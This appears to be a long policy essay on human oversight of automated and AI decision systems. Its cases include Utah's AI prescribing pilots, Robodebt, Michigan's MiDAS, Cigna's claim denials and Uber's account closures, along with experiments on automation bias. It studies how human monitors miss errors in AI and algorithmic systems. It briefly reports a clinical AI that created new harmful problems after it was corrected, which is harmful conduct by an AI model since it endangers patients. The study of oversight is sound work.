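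To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The state office also requires that the software has missed no "hard stops", cases it must block or hand over. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts want standards comparable to those for human doctors.

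If none of 100 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With no such events in 500 patients, it could still be about 0.6%. That uncertainty may be tolerable for a cream that patients can stop using, provided the serious events are treatable, but it is far too great for a drug that occasionally stops someone's heart. The number of cases required before each step should therefore rise with the worst plausible harm.

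The agreement rate also depends on how it is counted. Utah's earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the first physician agreed with 91% of the software's recommendations to renew, and at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The software would therefore meet a 95% threshold only on the second count. The stricter count is the better test for deciding whether to drop the requirement for a physician's approval, because one physician's doubt is currently enough to stop a prescription.

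The physicians and the software may also agree because they share an error. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) quotes researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine who found nothing in public materials to show that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Some of the drugs it renews require blood tests to be used safely. A physician who sees only what the software has collected may agree with it and be wrong for the same reason. Before each step, reviewers should check some cases against the patient's full record, and the state should find out how those patients are doing some weeks later.

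Utah has already tightened one of Doctronic's conditions. The original agreement allowed the company to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the revised one requires 250 in each group of medicines. This makes sense because success with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence that the company will succeed with asthma inhalers. The revised agreement also drops two drugs, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

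### Going back a stage

Staging protects people only if the state can return to an earlier stage. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and after a report physicians must again review every prescription. The state can also end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

Utah officials have so far been reluctant to stop a pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked them to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That was a reasonable answer at the first stage, but officials will not be able to give it at the third, when they would have to judge the same request on the results of a sample.

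Full review resumes automatically after a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach. These are sudden failures, and a slow decline is easier to miss. If Nolla's software writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are dangerous, there is a 59% chance that a 10% sample contains none of them. The state could add a trigger based on how often the software agrees with physicians, but the threshold would need to allow for chance. Software that agrees with physicians 95% of the time overall would score below 95% in more than a third of monthly samples of 100. It would score below 90% only about 1% of the time, so a result that low would be a good reason to restore full review.

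The company would also need enough physicians to review every prescription again. That means ten times as many files as a 10% sample, and twenty times as many readings if two physicians must approve each one. If Nolla had meanwhile cut its medical staff, patients would wait, and the state would be under pressure to leave the software running. Limiting monthly prescriptions according to the number of physicians on call would keep a return to full review possible. Someone would also have to contact the patients already using the wrong cream.

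## The case for checking the whole system rather than single decisions

Even if legislators choose between a prior human decision and review on request separately for each kind of decision, a person still examines one file at a time. That person may notice that the software misapplied a rule. But if the rule itself is wrong, every file can look correct, because the software did what its designers intended. Some critics therefore want most human effort to go into examining the whole system, both before an organisation adopts it and while it runs.

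### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2021) makes a detailed version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some emphasize that officials may depart from the software's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first, which depends on experiments with human deciders, is that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect of them. The second is that if reviewers can't catch the errors, requiring their review makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. The software's vendor can then say its product only gives advice, and the agency can say an official made the decision, so the official gets the blame for an error she had little chance of noticing.

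In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a commercial score that predicts reoffending at sentencing, even though the company kept its formula secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and relied on judges to use their own discretion. Having a judge make the final decision helped make the score acceptable, though nobody had shown that judges can tell when it is wrong.

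Green wants agencies to justify a system in two stages before they use it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. The agency would therefore carry the burden of proof, which under a right of appeal falls on the person the system has harmed.

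American policy has mostly favored checking single decisions. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI, in the White House's policy framework and in new state laws.

### How averaging produced false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of these ideas because the error was in the rule and affected hundreds of thousands of people. The Department of Human Services piloted it in 2015 and put it online in September 2016 to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages.

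Many Australian benefits depend by law on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only her earnings for the year. The department divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the earnings she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked her to explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or couldn't prove her actual earnings, it demanded money back.

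Suppose a student, Mia, works for half the year at A$1,000 a fortnight and claims no benefits. She then studies for 13 fortnights while receiving benefits, and correctly reports that she earns nothing. Averaged over the year, her A$13,000 income is A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates that the department overpaid her by A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in all. With the scheme's 10% "recovery fee", she receives a demand for A$2,502.50, although she owes nothing.

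A clerk who checked this calculation would find the arithmetic correct, but it rests on the mistaken assumption that Mia earned the same amount all year. Carney (2026) points out in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that the department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten of its clients had stable incomes. Carney is a law professor who sat for nearly forty years on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals.

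Human checks had previously kept such errors rare. Compliance officers looked at the files with the largest discrepancies and could require employers to supply wage records. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) reports that only 7% of the discrepancies led to a debt under the old procedure. The new scheme removed most of these checks and left people like Mia to find payslips, some from as far back as 2010 and from employers that no longer existed. The department went from raising 20,000 debts a year to 20,000 a week at the peak. In total it raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

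Requiring officials to decide before the demands went out would have helped if it had meant restoring the old procedure, but it would have changed very little if they had only approved the software's averages.

### What the tribunals decided

People could contest a debt, first inside the department and then at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. Those who reached the tribunal usually did well. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports the royal commission's count of the tribunal's first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022. The tribunal questioned the use of averaging to establish a debt in 431 of them and accepted it in the circumstances of the case in about 114.

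Carney made one of the 431 decisions himself, in March 2017. Before the hearing, he ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to attend. It did not attend, and its written submissions did not answer two of the questions or address whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaging was unlawful, and that an average could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt in law.

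The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge this ruling, but the department kept averaging. It reasoned that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. Lawyers use the term *administrative non-acquiescence* when an agency obeys a ruling in the individual case but continues the policy that the ruling rejected.

The tribunal's structure made this easy. It held first-tier hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, so later appellants could not cite them, and the department did not mention them. Second-tier decisions were usually public, but people who had won had no reason to go there, and the department never appealed when it lost. In May 2018 an internal recommendation was not to appeal one loss because doing so would have put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

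The rulings were not widely known within the department either. Nobody told its secretary about them, although the law required the secretary to take account of relevant tribunal decisions. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran internal reviews admitted to the royal commission that she had never read the 2017 decision. Anyone who contested a debt had to go through those internal reviews before going to the tribunal. Carney estimates that only one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. Based on the count of 545 decisions, the share was slightly higher, about one in 1,460, but still very small.

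Review on request therefore corrected individual decisions for the few people who persisted, and it had identified the fault in the system by early 2017 at the latest. The failure came afterwards, because people outside the department could not read the rulings and its staff did not have to change the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Federal Court's observation in a later class action that the department could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or taking the legal question to a court.

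### The checks on the whole scheme

Two forms of system-wide oversight failed in Robodebt, a case often cited as an argument for such oversight. The first was approval in advance. Government lawyers advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, but the submission on which a cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor this advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the submission.

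The second was an investigation by the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies and can also start inquiries without a complaint. In April 2017, a month after Carney's ruling, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with legislative requirements. The department, which had paused the scheme in January 2017, then resumed it. In 2018, Carney criticised the Ombudsman for not pressing the question of whether the debts were legal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

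Public litigation did more. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid challenged two people's debts in the Federal Court, and the government cancelled the first debt before the court ruled on it. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging broke the law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and later that month it agreed to court orders declaring the second person's debt invalid. It ended the scheme in June 2020.

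An individual case thus helped end a systemic error that an official investigation had missed. The important differences from the tribunal's 431 decisions were that the court sat in public and its ruling would have bound the government in other cases.

Green's two stages might have stopped Robodebt earlier, but only if the people reviewing it had honest information. An agency that had to prove its method in public would have had to compare averaged earnings with real payslips, which would have shown that the method was unreliable. The cabinet committee had the power to reject the scheme but never saw the relevant facts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that agencies attach legal advice to new policy proposals and state whether a proposal needs a change in the law.

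### Dutch officials and judges

In the Netherlands, people made most of the decisions, and the result was similar. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and demanded it back from those it suspected of fraud or mistakes. A model that scored the risk of errors helped select files for officials to examine. For years, officials applied an "all or nothing" rule. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid the last €500 of her own contribution might have to repay the full €10,000.

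Parents could appeal, but the courts were less help than the Australian tribunal. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the strict rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount. A lawyer inside the authority had warned in 2017 that it was treating a group of parents unlawfully, but her superiors did not act. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

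Human review before and after the decision did not protect these parents, because officials and judges applied the same harsh repayment rule. The software made things worse by singling out particular families for scrutiny, for a time using nationality to do so. Better software with the same rule would still have ruined people who had made small mistakes, so an audit would have had to examine the rule as well as the model.

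### Laws that connect a case to the system

Some laws try to make a finding in one case, or a pattern across many, lead to a change in the system.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(3) | The platform's own oversight or evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights | Steps to avoid such decisions in future, including, where appropriate, modifying the system or ending its use |
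| Platform Work Directive, Article 11(3) | A decision about a worker turns out to have infringed her rights | The same steps, as well as correction or compensation for the worker |
| EU AI Act, Articles 20 and 26 | The system's provider finds that it breaks the Act, or its deployer has reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | The provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it; the deployer suspends its use and reports the risk |
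| Australia's tribunal legislation of 2024 | The tribunal identifies a systemic issue in its cases | Its president informs ministers and agencies |

The Platform Work Directive most directly links individual review to changes in the system. If Ines wins her review because the suspension infringed her rights, Article 11(3) requires the platform to act to prevent similar decisions, which in her case would mean updating the map. The department in Australia had no comparable duty after losing to an individual at the tribunal. Article 10(3) imposes the duty even if no courier complains, which matters for people who don't know that an algorithm has treated them unfairly.

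The words "where appropriate" leave the platform enough discretion that it could decide one reminder to its staff is enough. A factual mistake about a bridge does not automatically infringe Ines's rights, so she would need a term in her contract or a national law that makes a groundless suspension wrongful. Both provisions concern future decisions, so neither requires the platform to look for couriers who have already lost their accounts because of the same map.

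Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used for employment, credit and public benefits. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Baum and Laux argue that this is structurally different from the human involvement that many people read into Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 calls for people who are genuinely prepared to intervene and correct the system, but it does not require a person to take part in every decision.

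The same employee may have both jobs, which Baum and Laux regard as a problem for the system's designers to solve. A platform might ask the person who approves suspensions to also watch for patterns in the model's mistakes. She would then have to notice errors that she had approved. The platform could reduce this problem by giving a second person the statistics and the authority to stop the model.

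These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the Act may not cover a scheme like Robodebt. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules defined entirely by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is probably such a rule. A legislature worried about mass errors would do better to cover all automated decisions, including those made with simple software.

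### What an audit leaves undone

The obvious objection to system-wide checks is that they do not get Mia her money back. An auditor might report that 60% of debts are wrong without deciding whether hers is one of them. Even if the agency fixes the software the next day, a debt collector will still be pursuing her.

Australia's current rules for job seekers show how long this can last. Software helps suspend payments to people who appear to have missed appointments or other obligations. According to Carney's 2026 lecture, the Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that the system was breaking the law, partly because nobody had programmed in a legislative change requiring officials to consider each person's circumstances before imposing certain penalties. The consultancy Deloitte could not give assurance that any aspect of the system complied with the law. It found that 194,670 of the 641,135 people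 subject to these rules had a payment suspended in a single quarter.

Those audits covered decisions by employment-service providers that move job seekers towards a penalty. Job seekers can't take these decisions to the tribunal because they don't count as reviewable. But the audits did not end the problem. Carney expects repairs to take perhaps two years or more, because private companies run the service under long contracts and the government can't just switch the system off. In the meantime, people whose payments stop still need to buy food, and the Ombudsman called the effect of even a short suspension potentially "catastrophic".

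Organisations can also capture the people who audit them. In 2017 the Ombudsman depended for documents on officials who had an interest in defending the scheme. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can limit the audit to narrow questions, such as whether the software calculates averages correctly. Capture is not inevitable, since the government itself commissioned Deloitte's unfavourable report. But an auditor needs access to records the organisation would rather not show, and a way to publish the results without its permission.

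Australia has strengthened the Ombudsman's access to records and given public servants a duty to assist investigations. The royal commission also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted every recommendation at least in principle, but Carney reports that a later government consultation paper overlooked oversight and enforcement entirely.

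An auditor's findings may have no effect even when they are public. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that good internal research at Facebook on polarisation and extremism did not by itself bring about structural change. An affected person with a legal claim is harder to ignore, because a court can order the organisation to respond.

Some supporters of systemic oversight would cut back individual rights. *Spectrum AI*, a paper hosted by Stanford, argues that a fixation on rights and procedure often hampers effective government, and that an absolute right to opt out of AI review can backfire if the human alternative is worse. This is a reasonable objection to giving everybody the same elaborate procedure, but a poor reason to abolish appeals, because in Robodebt the tribunal's individual decisions were the best official evidence that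 the scheme was unlawful. Audits and appeals can also offset some of each other's weaknesses if the law connects them.

### Sampling with fresh evidence

Random sampling would have exposed Robodebt quickly if the reviewers had obtained payslips. If half of the debts were wrong, the chance of finding fewer than five wrong ones in a random sample of 30 would be about 1 in 34,000. A small team could perhaps check 30 files in a fortnight. But if the reviewers had only repeated the income averaging, they could have missed the errors however many files they sampled.

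Sampling is much worse at finding local errors. Suppose Ines's platform suspends 2,000 couriers in a month, 20 of them because of the closed bridge. A random sample of 100 files has a 36% chance of including none of the 20, and even if it includes one, the reviewer may not know about the bridge. The couriers would mention it in their appeals. The platform therefore needs appeals to find errors that don't show in its own records, as well as sampling to find common errors that people don't contest.

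An independent body should choose the sample, or at least the method for choosing it. It should also have people who did not design or run the system check some of the files, and those people should be allowed to question the rule. The review also has to correct individual cases, so a reviewer who finds a false debt in the sample should cancel it without waiting for an appeal.

### Making reversals public

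Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an earlier tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions that contain significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for policy. Its president can refer an important case to a senior panel, whose decisions other members usually have to consider when they deal with similar issues. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing. The tribunal's *ART Corporate Plan 2025–26* (2025) says it has set up a framework for identifying systemic issues and notifying others of them.

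Kyrou, then president of the old tribunal, was confident that these reforms would together prevent another Robodebt. Kyrou argued that under them, a case like Carney's in March 2017 would have gone to the senior panel and led to a public decision. An agency could still avoid a ruling by settling with the individual on generous terms, but Kyrou responded that the president could alert ministers and a separate review council at the same time.

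Carney is less optimistic, because the tribunal can recognise a pattern only if enough people appeal. A later dispute also shows the limits of publicity. In August 2024 the old tribunal rejected the method officials had used for years to allocate wages between benefit periods. Two months later the Department of Social Services announced that it would review affected debts under its own interpretation of the law rather than the tribunal's. The Federal Court later also found the earlier practice unlawful, but for different reasons. The department's resistance was at least visible this time, so others could challenge it.

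The people who run the system also have to learn about reversals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies whose decisions often go to the tribunal and found that only two had an agency-wide plan for learning from the results. It recommended quarterly reports to senior managers on how often the tribunal overturns decisions and how many cases end in settlement or withdrawal. Counting settlements matters because an agency that settles every case it expects to lose would otherwise appear to make few mistakes.

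### Reopening similar cases

Publishing a ruling helps people who know about it and have the energy to use it. A duty to reopen similar cases automatically would help the others. If a reviewer traced Ines's suspension to an error in the map, the platform would have to find every suspension that relied on the same error and restore those accounts without waiting for the couriers to ask.

Australia did something similar for Robodebt more than three years after Carney's ruling. The government cancelled all demands based wholly or partly on averaging and repaid the money it had collected, even to people who had never appealed. A standing duty could start with the first reasoned decision that finds a common fault, and suspend the collection of similar debts while the agency appeals or investigates. The royal commission recommended that officials not recover a debt while somebody disputes it, unless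 a law expressly allows them to. A reopening rule would extend that *suspensive effect* to people with the same problem who have not disputed anything.

The organisation has to be able to find the similar cases. The old tribunal did not label appeals as Robodebt cases, so the royal commission's staff had to identify them by hand years later. An organisation that logs the rule, the data source and the software version behind each decision can find them with a database search.

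Reopening every file can still be expensive. In the dispute about allocating wages, the government chose a compensation scheme costing A$286 million over recalculating each payment, because the errors were often small and went back as far as 2004. A standard payment reaches people sooner, but it gives too little to some and too much to others. The errors had left some people underpaid and others overpaid, so recalculation could have left some owing money. A law on reopening should say whether the organisation may collect such debts, because people who fear a new bill have a reason not to want their files reopened.

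## Do people who decide first catch the machine's errors?

The case for a prior human decision depends largely on the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that people reject. It should be read alongside the wrongful override rate, the share of correct recommendations that people reject, because an employee who rejected every proposed suspension would catch every error but also let every dishonest courier keep working. Suppose a platform's software proposes 1,000 suspensions, 50 of them wrong, and an employee rejects 20 of the wrong ones and 19 of the 950 correct ones. Her catch rate is 40% and her wrongful override rate is 2%.

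Some researchers instead measure automation bias by how often people agree with the AI's recommendations, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) does in an experiment on parole decisions. Agreement of 90% would be reasonable if the AI were right 90% of the time, but alarming if it were right 60% of the time.

### Risk scores and mammograms

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran the best-known early experiments in 2019. They asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss their court date if released before trial, and showed some of them a computer's risk score. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They were also poor at judging the accuracy of the score and of their own predictions.

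Online workers paid by the task have little reason to study a stranger's file. A later review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts doing realistic work.

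But even experts can be misled by a machine's errors. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

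### Experiments since 2025

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts on estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. They made each estimate alone before seeing the AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI's advice moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. It corrected an initial mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. On this measure, the experts would have done slightly better without the AI.

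The wrong reversals amount to 7% of all 560 assessments. That total includes assessments where the AI was right and ones where the expert and the AI independently made the same mistake, so it doesn't follow that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors.

The same caution applies to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw advice, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

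In the easier rounds, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. These percentages are of all trials, so if half of the advice was wrong, the rates for wrong advice alone would be about twice as high. They also leave out anyone who had already made the same mistake as the AI. That may have been common among the public, who identified only 52% of the aircraft in practice rounds, compared with 77% for the cadets. People who can barely do the task will approve many wrong recommendations even if they have no bias towards the machine.

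The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told testing was still going on. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain this, but they can't prove it, and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

Results are better where people can check the advice against evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt-collection cases against legal requirements. Software suggested whether each requirement was met and highlighted the passages in the court file that supported its answer. Students with this help were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those without it. The largest gains, up to 62% fewer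 errors, came on requirements that involved searching many documents.

In the newest experiments, people supervise an AI through a long piece of work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on a scientist who oversaw a team of AI agents running X-ray measurements. In three experiments, the scientist caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialised agents' errors. In one case, the scientist noticed that the measuring positions stayed on a 0.05 mm grid although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm. The agents also corrected the scientist, for example when the scientist gave them the wrong data folder. These results come from one team in one laboratory, so they can't establish a general rate, but they are a reason not to assume that an overseer sees most errors.

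An agent that keeps working after a rejection can also repeat the error. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tested what happened after a clinical AI made its first mistake in a case. Without any intervention, the AI resolved the mistake by the next checkpoint in 24% of cases. A bare rejection did little better, at 16% to 32% in three sets of cases, while a structured correction raised the share to between 67% and 79%. But new, potentially harmful problems followed 28% to 33% of structured corrections, compared with 16% to 25% of bare rejections. A reviewer who corrects such a system therefore has to check the case again afterward.

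### Overrides in working offices

The most encouraging field evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help them decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the workers followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The workers had other information about the family and the call, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

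Override rates also change over time. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe how Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions when the state introduced a risk tool, then gradually returned towards their earlier habits. A high override rate does not prove that people are checking carefully. A 2006 review found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of computerised drug-safety warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, and people who routinely dismiss warnings can easily dismiss an important one.

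The Los Angeles court where Worledge and colleagues obtained their cases shows how people perform under a heavy workload without a machine's advice. Debt buyers ask for up to 30,000 default judgments a year there, and only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond. Court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request, and the average file is 55 pages, so they have less than five seconds a page. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors the creditor should have had to correct first. If 4% is typical, about 1,200 people a year lose cases that the court should have rejected.

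### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Sometimes a required human decision hardly takes place. Many US states require an insurance company's doctors to review claims before the company rejects them on medical grounds. According to ProPublica, doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of diagnoses that justified the test or treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, a doctor signed the denial in a batch with others. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

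Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had spent eight hours every working day on claims alone, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Cigna called the report "riddled with factual errors". The company says it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has received them, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims checked this way. The denials make up less than 1% of all its claims, and a doctor's office can resubmit one with a corrected code. Cigna describes the software as simple sorting technology without AI, and says its medical directors review the claims where codes do not match. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* adds that Cigna says each claim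 gets an individual review and doctors receive no more than 50 at a time. The former doctor described the same batch size, so the dispute is about how doctors review the claims in each batch.

The speed of the denials limits what errors a doctor could have caught, though it doesn't show how many denials were wrong, since a good list of codes could be right nearly every time. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and Cigna refused to pay $350 for the blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. An independent doctor later reviewed his medical record and concluded that the test had been necessary. Former employees told ProPublica that the Cigna doctors who signed PxDx denials did not open patients' medical records.

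American courts may yet decide whether this counts as review. Courthouse News reports that Judge Dale Drozd allowed some policyholders to pursue a claim that Cigna broke its own requirement to have a doctor assess whether care was needed. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* calls the 31 March 2025 ruling a partial win, because the plaintiffs had to amend parts of their complaint. The judge did not decide whether the plaintiffs' account was true.

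### Two employees in Kraków

An Amsterdam court had to answer a similar question about Uber after four drivers lost their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its software only raised the suspicion, and two members of its risk team had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 a lower court accepted this as human involvement, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that decision for three of the drivers on 4 April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber's internal rules told the team to look beyond the software's information, but Uber did not show the court how its employees had influenced the outcome. There was also no evidence that anyone had let the three drivers give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków team spoke to a driver after a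 temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' side, quotes the finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible. It is sensible to look for an interview, since an employee could learn about Ines's bridge that way. But the judges were assessing whether a person had taken part, and they didn't know how many errors the team caught. A log showing that the team had rejected, say, 300 of 2,000 fraud flags, and why, would have been much better evidence than an internal rule.

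### Michigan's two error rates

Michigan offers a rare comparison between decisions made by software alone and decisions that a person also handled. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud and impose penalties. The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

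| How the agency made the finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed 43,928 findings in total, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from an earlier review of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

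The error rate was roughly half as high in the cases that investigators handled, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The re-examination also covered only people who had received a penalty. Without the people whom investigators cleared, nobody can calculate the share of the machine's errors that investigators caught.

A rough calculation suggests that the investigators can't account for the whole gap. Suppose 85% of the cases they received were wrong, as in the other group, and they never cleared anyone who was guilty. To reach 22,589 findings of which 44% were wrong, they would have had to receive about 84,000 cases and clear about 62,000 people. That is hard to believe, because Michigan Public put the number of fraud cases the system flagged in this period at 53,633. The investigators probably caught some errors, but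 the cases they received were probably also less often wrong to begin with.

Michigan's investigators still approved nearly 10,000 fraud findings that the agency later reversed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had handled. In 72% of them, the agency had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on averages over a year. The investigators were following agency practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed, so checking each file more carefully would not have prevented these errors.

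In another 15% of reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Staff had also been in contact with claimants the first time, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so one attempt evidently did not always produce the relevant facts.

In most of the fraud findings the agency reversed, the person had received money she wasn't entitled to but had not intended to cheat, so the error was about intent. The software could detect an overpayment from the records, but an obvious first step in deciding whether someone lied is to ask her.

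The state said that from August 2015 a person reviewed every fraud flag. Michigan Public (2016) reported that many people involved in the process doubted this, and a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center said the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically. Claimants could not check, because the letter they received looked the same whether or not a person had read the file.

### Raising the catch rate

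Giving reviewers more time would help in Los Angeles, where the research assistants who re-checked the court's files took 14 minutes on average, more than three times as long as the court's attorneys. But more time doesn't stop a machine's suggestions from swaying people. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experts gave up correct judgments about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, although their errors were larger when they had to hurry.

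How much work it takes to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. Many organisations use software that lets an employee approve with one click but requires a written explanation, or a supervisor's consent, if she refuses. Asking for the same explanation either way would remove this bias towards approval but slow approvals down.

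It is less certain whether writing reasons makes people more careful. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people who knew they would have to account for their performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors. But staff who write reasons for every file can paste in the same sentence each time, and nobody may read it. It would be more useful to have them name the piece of evidence, apart from the software's score, that supports the decision. Ines's reviewer would have to write down "the map", and might then think to check its date.

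In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested making people decide before they see the machine's output, along with similar ways of making them think first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. All the cadets and pathology experts also judged first, so those experiments don't show whether doing so helped. Deciding first also uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found more generally that it is hard to help people judge an AI they know to be right most, but not all, of the time.

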